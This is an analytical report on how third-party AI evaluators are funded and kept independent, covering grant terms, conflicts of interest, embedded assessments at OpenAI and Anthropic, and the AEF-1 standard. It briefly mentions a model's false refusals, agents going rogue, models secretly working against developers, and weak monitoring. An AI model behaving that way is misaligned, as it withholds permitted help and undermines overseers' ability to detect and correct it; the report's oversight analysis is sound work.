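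OpenAI, the company, had covered SecureBio's costs for that assessment. The Detection employee considers this a closer tie than the grant, because the money went to the division that wrote the report, with no internal barrier. He is right, but the grant is probably many times larger, and evaluators may also care whether their colleagues keep their jobs.

He does not expect the Foundation to ask for a milder report. If anyone used Detection's funding to pressure the AI division, he says he would object publicly and, if necessary, resign. He worries more that evaluators could slowly become more generous without anyone asking them to. He sees the same danger in donations from Anthropic's employees, since SecureBio also tests Anthropic's models, and he has asked outsiders to point out reports that are unfairly kind or, from overcorrection, unfairly harsh. That request is probably more useful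 than his promise to resign, because a slow change may never produce an event that would justify resigning.

### How much one critical report proves

The GPT-5.5 report is good evidence that SecureBio did not simply hide bad news to win the grant. How much it should raise a reader's trust depends on whether a weaker evaluator would also have reported the bad news.

Suppose a reader is 70 per cent confident that an evaluator resists pressure from funders. An evaluator that resists pressure would publish a serious flaw 95 per cent of the time. One that gives in might still publish it 60 per cent of the time, because other people would probably find the flaw anyway and hiding it would damage the evaluator's reputation. A critical report should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 79 per cent. If an evaluator that gives in would publish the flaw just 20 per cent of the time, the same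 report should raise it to about 92 per cent.

A critical report is therefore most convincing when the evaluator could easily have kept the flaw secret. GPT-5.5's false refusals seem harder to hide, since anyone with a similar set of questions could probably have noticed them once the model was on sale. Several critical reports would be better evidence than one. Under the first set of assumptions, five reports would raise the reader's confidence from 70 to about 96 per cent if each were independent evidence. They would count for less than that, because the same people would have written them under similar conditions.

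A critical report can still be milder than it would have been without the grant. Readers of the concerns SecureBio published cannot tell whether someone softened a sentence or decided against an extra test. The danger that worries the Detection employee would mostly take these forms, so the GPT-5.5 report is not enough to rule it out.

The report's timing also limits what it proves. In April, SecureBio was only hoping for a grant. By the summer of 2027, Detection will have spent much of the money and will probably want more, since SecureBio says a system able to protect a whole country would need significantly more funding. Few other donors could pay for one. The AI division's reports on OpenAI in the months before a decision on further funding will be a harder test of the division's independence.

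A better check would compare SecureBio's reports on OpenAI with its reports on other developers, from before and after August 2026. Outside specialists could score how seriously each report treats a similar weakness, with the company and model names removed. If the scores for OpenAI fell after the grant while the others stayed the same, readers would have reason to worry, even if each report looked reasonable on its own.

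Other evaluators that want this kind of grant must first decide whether the Foundation counts as part of OpenAI. FAR.AI's 10 per cent limit covers charities that act on a developer's behalf, and people could disagree about whether the Foundation does. The directors it shares with OpenAI are a good reason to count it.

### The fortunes of company staff

Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets combines money from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Berger told Smith that even his figure of about $40 billion a year would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

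Ransohoff noted that the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave more quickly. It could just as easily be much smaller:

| Combined assets | Share given away each year | Annual giving |
|---|---|---|
| $740 billion | 13.5% | $100 billion |
| $370 billion (original estimate) | 10% | $37 billion |
| $185 billion | 5% | $9 billion |
| $370 billion | 1% | $3.7 billion |

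The OpenAI Foundation's current pace is closest to the last row. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. At that rate, it would approve about $1.5 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of its $167 billion. A new foundation needs time to hire staff and find good projects, but this is still far below $40 billion a year.

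Testing costs so little by comparison that even the lowest figure in the table matters. If evaluators received 1 per cent of $3.7 billion, they would have $37 million a year, enough to fund seven lines of research at the $5 million that METR thought each of its own could use in 2026. Money from AI shares could become the field's main source of income even if the great boom in giving never happens.

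To reach $40 billion, Berger also assumed that both companies would list their shares on a stock exchange, and so far only Anthropic has. It began trading on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The listing valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026)). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the price rose to almost $115 during the first day and closed at just over $97. A planned gift of 10,000 shares was therefore worth almost $1.15 million at the day's peak and about $970,000 at the close.

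OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, but in September Sam Altman ruled one out for 2026, saying the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment first (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

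*'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. Whether a donor has sold matters a great deal to an evaluator. A current employee with most of their wealth in Anthropic shares can lose money because of a bad report, whereas a former employee who no longer owns any shares cannot, though they may still have friends at the company. An evaluator that doesn't want to copy METR's complete ban could accept money only from people who have sold their shares, but it would have to rely on donors to tell the truth about their finances.

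Shareholders in one AI company can also gain from a harsh report about another. If Anthropic's staff fund an evaluator that tests both companies, they benefit when it is lenient with Anthropic or harsh on OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite interest. Money from both sides might reduce the bias towards either company, but all these donors would still benefit from reports that make AI as a whole look safe to buy.

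This rivalry makes Coefficient Giving's position delicate. Berger rejected the label "Anthropic Foundation" and told Smith that Coefficient does not have the same personal stakes in the companies' disputes as others do. He said it tries to share notes with the OpenAI Foundation and that their work overlaps in several areas, including AI resilience. The OpenAI Foundation hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to run its work on diseases.

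Berger's answer fits Coefficient's finances so far, because most of its money has come from a Facebook fortune. It will be less convincing if Anthropic's staff become major donors. If Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1.5 billion a year and Anthropic's staff gave the same, half of Coefficient's money would come from people at one of the companies its grantees test. Coefficient could help evaluators judge this risk by publishing how much of its money each year comes from current and former staff of each AI company, without naming donors.

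### If AI shares fall

The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Its main example is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. If AI shares pay for future grants like Coefficient's to Redwood, a fall in share prices would shrink the budget for scrutiny just when, according to The Next Web, the case for it was growing stronger.

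The first half of this argument is convincing because something similar has already happened. Coefficient paused most new AI safety grants in 2022 after Meta's shares fell and FTX collapsed. The second half depends on why prices fall. If a serious accident caused the fall, the public would immediately need more testing. Developers short of money might also cut their own safety teams. But if customers had lost interest in AI, developers might build fewer powerful models, leaving less to test.

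Funders can prepare for a fall in AI share prices. An evaluator might spend $10 million a year and get $6 million of that from people who own AI shares. If the shares lost half their value and these donors reduced their gifts in proportion, the evaluator would lose $3 million a year. A reserve of $6 million would cover that loss for two years, so the evaluator could keep all its staff while it looked for other donors.

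The best time to build such a reserve is when share prices are high, but donors may be least willing to sell then. Someone who expects Anthropic's shares to double can reasonably argue that waiting will allow a gift twice as large. But they would have less to give after a crash, when an evaluator might need the money most. A reserve also makes the evaluator more independent in good times, since it can afford to lose a donor who dislikes its findings.

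### The complaint against safety-minded funders

OpenAI has made the opposite complaint, that people who fear AI are paying for criticism of it. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to non-profits that criticised the company. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms for several months. One of Tarbell's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risks and was among the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

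OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, because readers should know when a group in a story has helped to pay its writer, but this did not make the story wrong. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said Tarbell never directs its fellows' coverage, and accused OpenAI of attacking the reporting without addressing its findings. Coefficient, which also funds Tarbell, said it has no involvement in coverage decisions.

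Tani thought the fellows had done interesting work, some of it positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic, but he advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor, which published his article, had also briefly taken a Tarbell fellow. A media ethics specialist declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved, which suggests that these funders' money has spread widely.

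Critics have raised the same issue in politics. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it described as "effectively created" by Coefficient, had funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. A funder with a strong view about AI was therefore helping to pay people who could influence AI law.

Promises not to interfere do not fully answer the complaint, because a funder that chooses people who already share its worries has no need to edit their work. Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient, so Coefficient's opinion about which subjects matter has a large effect on what Epoch can afford to study. If most donors think that engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI are the worst dangers, evaluators who want to study fraud or discrimination may never get started. The published reports could then give a distorted picture of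 AI's risks even if each one is accurate.

Such a bias is still easier to correct than a financial one. A donor who fears AI can change their mind without losing money when a test shows that a model is safe. A bad result would cost the OpenAI Foundation money whatever its directors believed. However, the two biases could combine. If Anthropic's staff became Coefficient's main donors, many of them would probably both worry about AI and profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. An evaluator with a grant from Coefficient would then need very strong evidence to convince OpenAI's supporters that such a report was fair.

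In 2025, during litigation over its restructuring, OpenAI also sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence) to non-profits that had criticised it, asking who funded them. The question is reasonable, and evaluators should answer it publicly without a court order. But a small non-profit that receives a subpoena may have to spend its research money on lawyers, and other groups may keep quiet to avoid the same expense.

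The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the features of OpenAI's new structure that have unsettled leaders of other non-profits. The charity that controls OpenAI is now one of the largest potential funders of groups that might criticise the company. A group that published a harsh report could worry about both losing a grant and hearing from the company's lawyers, even if the people who choose the grants had nothing to do with the subpoenas.

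## Writing terms that protect a tester's independence

A written agreement can reduce the pressure that comes with a funder's money by fixing the funder's rights before anyone knows a test's result. Evaluators usually need two agreements, one with their funder and one with the developer whose models they test. The grant agreement is easier to get right, since a funder that wants credible tests has a reason to limit its own power.

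### Terms in the grant agreement

The field has no settled practice, so the periods in this table are only reasonable starting points.

| Term | What the agreement should provide | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The funder names a broad subject; the evaluator picks the models, questions and methods | Steering tests towards rivals or away from the funder's investments |
| Publication | The funder gets 14 days to point out factual errors and has no right of approval | Blocking a report, or delaying it until nobody cares |
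| Redaction | The funder may remove only listed kinds of information; the evaluator tells readers what kind is missing and whether it affected the conclusions | Hiding bad news as "confidential" |
| Length | At least three years, with early termination only for stated causes such as fraud | Stopping this year's money because of this year's report |
| Notice | 12 months before support ends | Sudden dismissals, and the threat of them |
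| Separate budgets | Testing has its own accounts, managers and reserve | Pressure through a grant to another division |
| Cooling-off | Staff wait a year before testing a former employer's models | Favours to old colleagues |
| Disclosure | The evaluator publishes the agreement, the amounts and any conflicts of interest | Promises that nobody outside can check |

A funder always influences the scope of testing, because it decides whether to pay for work on biology or on manipulation. It can leave narrower decisions, such as which models to test, to the evaluator. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation paid for tests of whether chatbots encourage self-harm, but only for Google's and Anthropic's products. Every result could be correct, and the public would still learn nothing about ChatGPT. Terms that let the evaluator add other models and publish those results too would remove this problem, and the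 funder would lose very little.

The evaluator should own its data as well as its text. In the antibody trials described earlier, results favoured the drug more often when the funder controlled the data and publication rights. A delay of more than 14 days makes sense when a report would show people how to get dangerous help from a model, but the agreement should still set a final publication date.

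A multi-year grant protects an evaluator only if the funder has committed the money for every year. If the board must approve each year's payment, the evaluator in effect has a series of one-year grants. But a funder that has committed the money must keep paying even if the evaluator becomes careless. The agreement could let the funder stop paying if the evaluator makes serious errors of method, but a funder that dislikes a report can always call it badly done. The two sides could name an outside reviewer in advance to decide whether such a complaint is really about the method.

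Separate budgets protect testers less than they appear to, because losing one division's large grant would still hurt the whole organisation, as SecureBio's case suggests. A reserve that managers may use only for testing would let the testers keep working while their colleagues looked for money.

Cooling-off periods are hard to apply in such a small field. A two-year ban on anyone who has worked for a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who know how these companies train models. Letting a former OpenAI employee test Anthropic's models immediately, but OpenAI's only after a year, would lose much less expertise. Moves from evaluators to developers are a bigger problem, because developers often hire from evaluators and California largely forbids contracts that stop people from changing employers. An evaluator can still require its staff to report any job talks with a developer,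 and can take them off that developer's tests the same day.

### What a harsh report could cost

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million a year, enough for two of the lines of research METR sought money for in 2025, and one funder supplies 60 per cent of it. The evaluator is about to publish a harsh report and expects it to reduce the chance that this funder renews from 90 per cent to 70. The expected loss is 20 per cent of $6 million, or $1.2 million.

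If the evaluator accepts no more than 25 per cent of its budget from any one funder, that funder gives at most $2.5 million and the expected loss is at most $0.5 million. The worst case is also less severe, because a reserve could plausibly replace $2.5 million for a year, whereas losing $6 million would mean dismissing more than half the staff.

| Arrangement | Money at risk in the next decision | Expected loss |
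|---|---|---|
| One funder gives 60%, one year at a time | $6m | $1.2m |
| The same funder, capped at 25% | $2.5m | $0.5m |
| Four funders at 25% each, all with the same interest | $10m | $2m |
| The 60% funder, early in a three-year grant | None yet | None until renewal |
| The 60% funder, when a three-year grant is up for renewal | $18m | $3.6m |

A cap helps only if the other funders would react differently. If all four own shares in the company that the report criticises, the evaluator risks 20 per cent of its budget. The cap should therefore count donors with the same financial interest as one donor. A cap can also shrink the evaluator. If its other donors must provide 75 per cent of the budget but cannot give more than $4 million, the total falls to about $5.3 million. Lowering the cap over several years would give the evaluator time to find new donors.

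A three-year grant protects the evaluator well at first, because a harsh report cannot affect money the funder has already committed. But a harsh report published just before renewal puts the next three years' funding, $18 million, at risk. A rolling grant reduces this risk because each year the funder decides only whether to add a third year to the two it has already promised. A harsh report then endangers one year's $6 million, and the evaluator has two years to replace it.

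The 20 points are invented, and a harsh report might also attract new donors. I doubt that anyone at an evaluator does this calculation before publishing, but people who know where most of their pay comes from can respond to the incentive without it.

Even with ideal funders, the evaluator can lose money if it offends a developer. Suppose donors give $3 million of its budget mainly because it can examine unreleased models, and would leave if the developer shut it out. If the harsh report makes that 20 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $0.6 million, which is more than the capped funder could cause.

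### How access terms have changed

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and both the contract terms and anything they learned from an unreleased model were confidential. A tester could therefore need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers and never made payment depend on the results, but that did little to limit its control over publication.

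METR's study of four companies in early 2026 had better terms. No company had a veto, and METR sent out a draft a week before publication only as notice. But the companies could still redact private information, and METR disclosed redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or customer would find them very useful.

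In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of evaluators working inside the company. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot remove its regulator. Sam Altman soon promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

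Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from building and using Anthropic's models | Employee-like access for six people, with company equipment and workspace |
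| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); later, its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour, for six people over four months |
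| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience |

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to independent testing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's findings could still make models safer, but rules about fees and grants do not cover a potential buyer's influence, so evaluators should also have to disclose takeover talks.

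### Who chooses the questions, and whom evaluators may ask

OpenAI had set out its plans for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts. The document gives four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company manages the risks of an activity adequately, built from specific claims that evidence can test. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Another area is the safeguards, which assessors would try to defeat using partial knowledge of how they work.

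These are good questions, but the company being assessed chose them. An assessor who works through a company's claims can easily miss a danger that those claims don't cover. Ahmad's document does ask assessors to look for risks that OpenAI has overlooked, and METR may set its own priorities at OpenAI within the selected training run. Whether assessors find anything unexpected will depend heavily on what they can see beyond the agreed material.

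NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the result fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access. Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

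OpenAI must approve employees before Apollo can have substantive conversations with them. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the evaluator must first involve OpenAI. An employee therefore could not report something embarrassing to Apollo without the company's knowledge. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

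Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees with the critics on one point, stating that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is one of the better terms in the agreements, because publishing refusals gives the developer a reason to avoid them. The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

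Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but agrees that it has not met Altman's pledge. That seems right. Six weeks of limited access can produce useful findings, and METR's position at Anthropic shows that a developer can offer more.

### Redactions, delays and disputes

Anthropic gives a reasonable explanation for keeping some information private. It says that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions about risk. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though EconoTimes adds that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

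For METR's first big report under this arrangement, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns by working inside a company.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

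The terms are stricter for information from conversations with OpenAI employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of a report by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't establish it independently.

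Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about such models. A developer may keep a model internal for months while staff and other AI systems rely on it, and outsiders have no other way to learn how it behaves. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people who can delay a release would at least learn of a bad result.

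The same committee hears disputes. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction or a refusal of access, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee. It can also go to the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, but in June at least two of its members were also voting members of OpenAI's board. A stronger agreement would send disputes to someone both sides had chosen and neither could remove.

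OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw immediately can help attackers. The case for delay is much weaker for other findings. If an assessor discovers that staff ignored a safety rule, a delay mainly protects the company's reputation. Agreements should therefore allow long delays only for findings that outsiders could use to cause harm.

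Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest cover shareholdings and dependence, as described earlier. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who will work on site, after checks for security, confidentiality and conflicts. A company has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets, but it could use this screening to exclude a known critic. Transluce could address this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and a general reason for each. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and workspace.

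### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic roughly show how far a donor-funded evaluator can go under different terms. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what METR thought before the company revised anything. Other evaluators should copy this practice.

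*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models pursuing unintended goals was low as of July. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, under an agreement that predated the October arrangement. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it.

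The review was still harsh. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic made no redactions. After the company's feedback, METR clarified some wording and improved its methodology but changed none of its conclusions.

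Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish that judgement but not the examples, so outsiders could not assess it for themselves.

Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published when it could have blocked it. Having no veto at all would be more reassuring, though, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows, and they can't tell from one published review how often companies block others.

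On 5 November METR published two more documents, this time based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The threshold depended partly on how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August with the private report that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied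 a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was accurate, so no outsider could have found this problem by checking the statement for errors. METR found the problem because it could read both versions, and it could tell the public because Anthropic let it describe the difference.

The second November document was METR's wider, heavily redacted study of the speed-up. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions are more damaging than they would be in a financial audit, where accountants mostly agree on how to read the figures.

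Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk mainly about outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that nobody can develop good safety standards if people have to rely on an evaluator's private judgement.

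Her argument favours publishing as much evidence as possible, but developers will sometimes have information that should stay secret. In those cases a second evaluator could read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. If METR thought the hidden evidence was reassuring and Apollo disagreed, readers would learn of an important disagreement without seeing the evidence. A donor could pay for the second reading, though the developer would still have to allow it.

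### What donors can ask of developers

Donors can refuse to fund work under bad terms, even though they do not sign the agreement between the evaluator and the developer. A donor could require that no developer may veto a report, that the evaluator may name any company that withdraws partway through an assessment, and that the evaluator publish its access terms. Transluce already plans to describe its conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

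If only one donor insists on these conditions, a developer can pick an evaluator with less demanding donors. The conditions would work better if the largest funders of testing adopted them together. They should also allow exceptions in an emergency, because after an accident like the Hugging Face breach it may be better to send in analysts under poor terms than to spend a month negotiating.

Donors can also help an evaluator withstand losing access. If the evaluator in the example set aside $2 million of its $10 million for testing models that anyone can buy, it could keep part of its team working and publishing about a developer's products after that developer cut off its access. It would still know nothing about unreleased models. A donor cannot make a developer accept an evaluator, whereas Gujarat's regulator could require factories to accept auditors chosen by lottery.

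## Funding the writing of safety standards

Evaluators and developers still negotiate access, redactions and publication one contract at a time. A shared standard could settle these terms in advance, and a law could then require developers to accept them. But someone has to pay the people who write it. Most people who know how to test an AI model work for a developer or an evaluator, so they would be writing rules for themselves or for each other.

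### From a measurement to a legal duty

A standard usually starts with research on how to measure something. Image recognition software, for example, should still work when a photograph is dark or blurred. Researchers first have to find out which distortions matter and how to measure the loss of accuracy. A committee can then agree on a requirement and a test that shows whether a product meets it. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) treats requirements and test procedures as separate layers and cites IEEE 3129-2023, a procedure for testing this kind of software.

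Tests for many of the dangers that evaluators study are still at the research stage. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that tests of models' capabilities were not on track to play the role people expected of them. If nobody can reliably measure whether a model would deceive its developer, a committee cannot set a sensible limit on deception, but it can still write rules about who should do the measuring and what they should publish.

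ISO and IEC, the formal standards bodies that jointly write international AI standards, give each participating country's standards organisation one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of those countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Turning a draft into an agreed text often takes about three years.

Companies can then adopt the standard voluntarily, their customers can demand it, or a law can refer to it. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU lists one of these standards in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirement, so the wording a committee chooses can decide what is legal in practice.

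In the United States, taxpayers fund some of the early drafting through NIST, the government's measurement agency. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes six task groups in which outside organisations work with the agency. One group deals with a "zero draft" on AI testing, a starting text that a standards body can develop into a formal standard.

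Policymakers sometimes skip these stages. Abdu and Jacobs argue in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* that policymakers invoke AI evaluations as if they were standards, although no committee has debated or agreed on them. A benchmark that three researchers wrote for a paper can then gain the same authority as a standard that dozens of countries approved.

### What a committee seat costs

Standards bodies generally do not pay the experts who write their standards. Employers cover the time and travel, which favours companies with a financial stake in the result. One specialist spending a fifth of their time on a committee for three years would cost about $278,000 at AVERI's rate of $464,000 per employee per year. Four meetings a year at $3,000 each would add $36,000 over the three years, for a total of about $314,000. A consumer group would pay lower salaries, but few could spend even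 half as much on one committee. A large developer could easily afford to send five people.

Ten such seats would cost a funder about $3.1 million, less than 3 per cent of the $130 million in resilience grants that Zaremba announced. The EU already partly funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in European standard-setting. These groups can comment on drafts but have no vote.

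NIST's consortium had more than 200 members when it began in 2024, and METR is one of them. Membership is a poor guide to influence, though, because an organisation that sends engineers to every drafting call will shape the text far more than one that only reads the final version. Committees could help funders see where money is needed by publishing who attended, who paid for their time and who proposed each change.

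Philanthropic money is easier to see before the committee stage. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences co-hosted a meeting on the reliability of AI agents with the benchmark consortium MLCommons (2025) and others. The 34 organisations that took part discussed what tests someone would want to see before launching an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. Such a meeting costs little compared with three years of committee work, yet it can determine which problems the committee later considers.

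Developers pay for preparatory work too. Google supported a report by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) that proposes common levels of access for outside testers and accompanying security controls. RUSI notes that the report's views are not necessarily Google's, but Google is one of the companies that would have to grant the access.

Hardly anyone pays to find out whether a standard achieved anything. In January, NIST (2026) published a method for evaluating the effects of AI standards, with examples of how to apply it. Funders could use such a method before paying for a second edition of a standard. For a standard on independent testing, they might count how many test reports disclose who paid for the testing, what access the evaluator had and what the developer removed, and compare the counts from before and after the standard's adoption.

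### AEF-1 and the people who wrote it

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) on 4 December 2025. This standard for evaluators did not go through ISO or any national body. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard as the work of Stosz and others; Conrad Stosz is Transluce's head of governance.

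The standard has five parts. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains what it does to comply with each:

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version close to the one the public will use and for one without safeguards, and tells readers if its access was too limited |
| Conflicts of interest | Takes no payment that depends on results, lets no developer control its research, and discloses other conflicts |
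| Control of analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and the writing |
| Disclosure of methods and results | Publishes which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and how long it had the model |
| Redaction | Withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, gives developers no power to hide bad results, and states whether redactions affect its conclusions |

These terms are stronger than those some evaluators have accepted. The standard also requires each evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy, but evaluators with very different policies can comply.

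Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from developers' employees. In 2025 Transluce received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These gifts were all unrestricted, and no developer gave money as an organisation. METR also uses AEF-1 but refuses gifts from developers' employees.

A rule against employees' gifts would therefore have cost Transluce, which chairs the Forum, 38 per cent of its income, and would have cost METR nothing. That does not mean Transluce kept such a rule out. Its disclosure is more precise than that of most evaluators, and there are respectable arguments for taking the money. But an organisation that would lose so much income is badly placed to decide whether the rule is necessary.

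### What the authors left out

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with conflict of interest rules in medicine and science. The standard is about 19 pages long, while the equivalent policy of the main medical journal editors' committee is about one page. Bak-Coleman found that nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI and that about a third are to its authors' own work. The standard does not cite the long research literature on conflicts of interest.

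His best example is the checklist question on whether anyone working on an evaluation currently also works for the developer or its direct competitors. The question does not cover past or future jobs. METR correctly answered "No" for its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one of the METR staff who worked on it was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. Another METR report, on OpenAI, credited a former OpenAI employee, whose recent job does not appear in the checklist.

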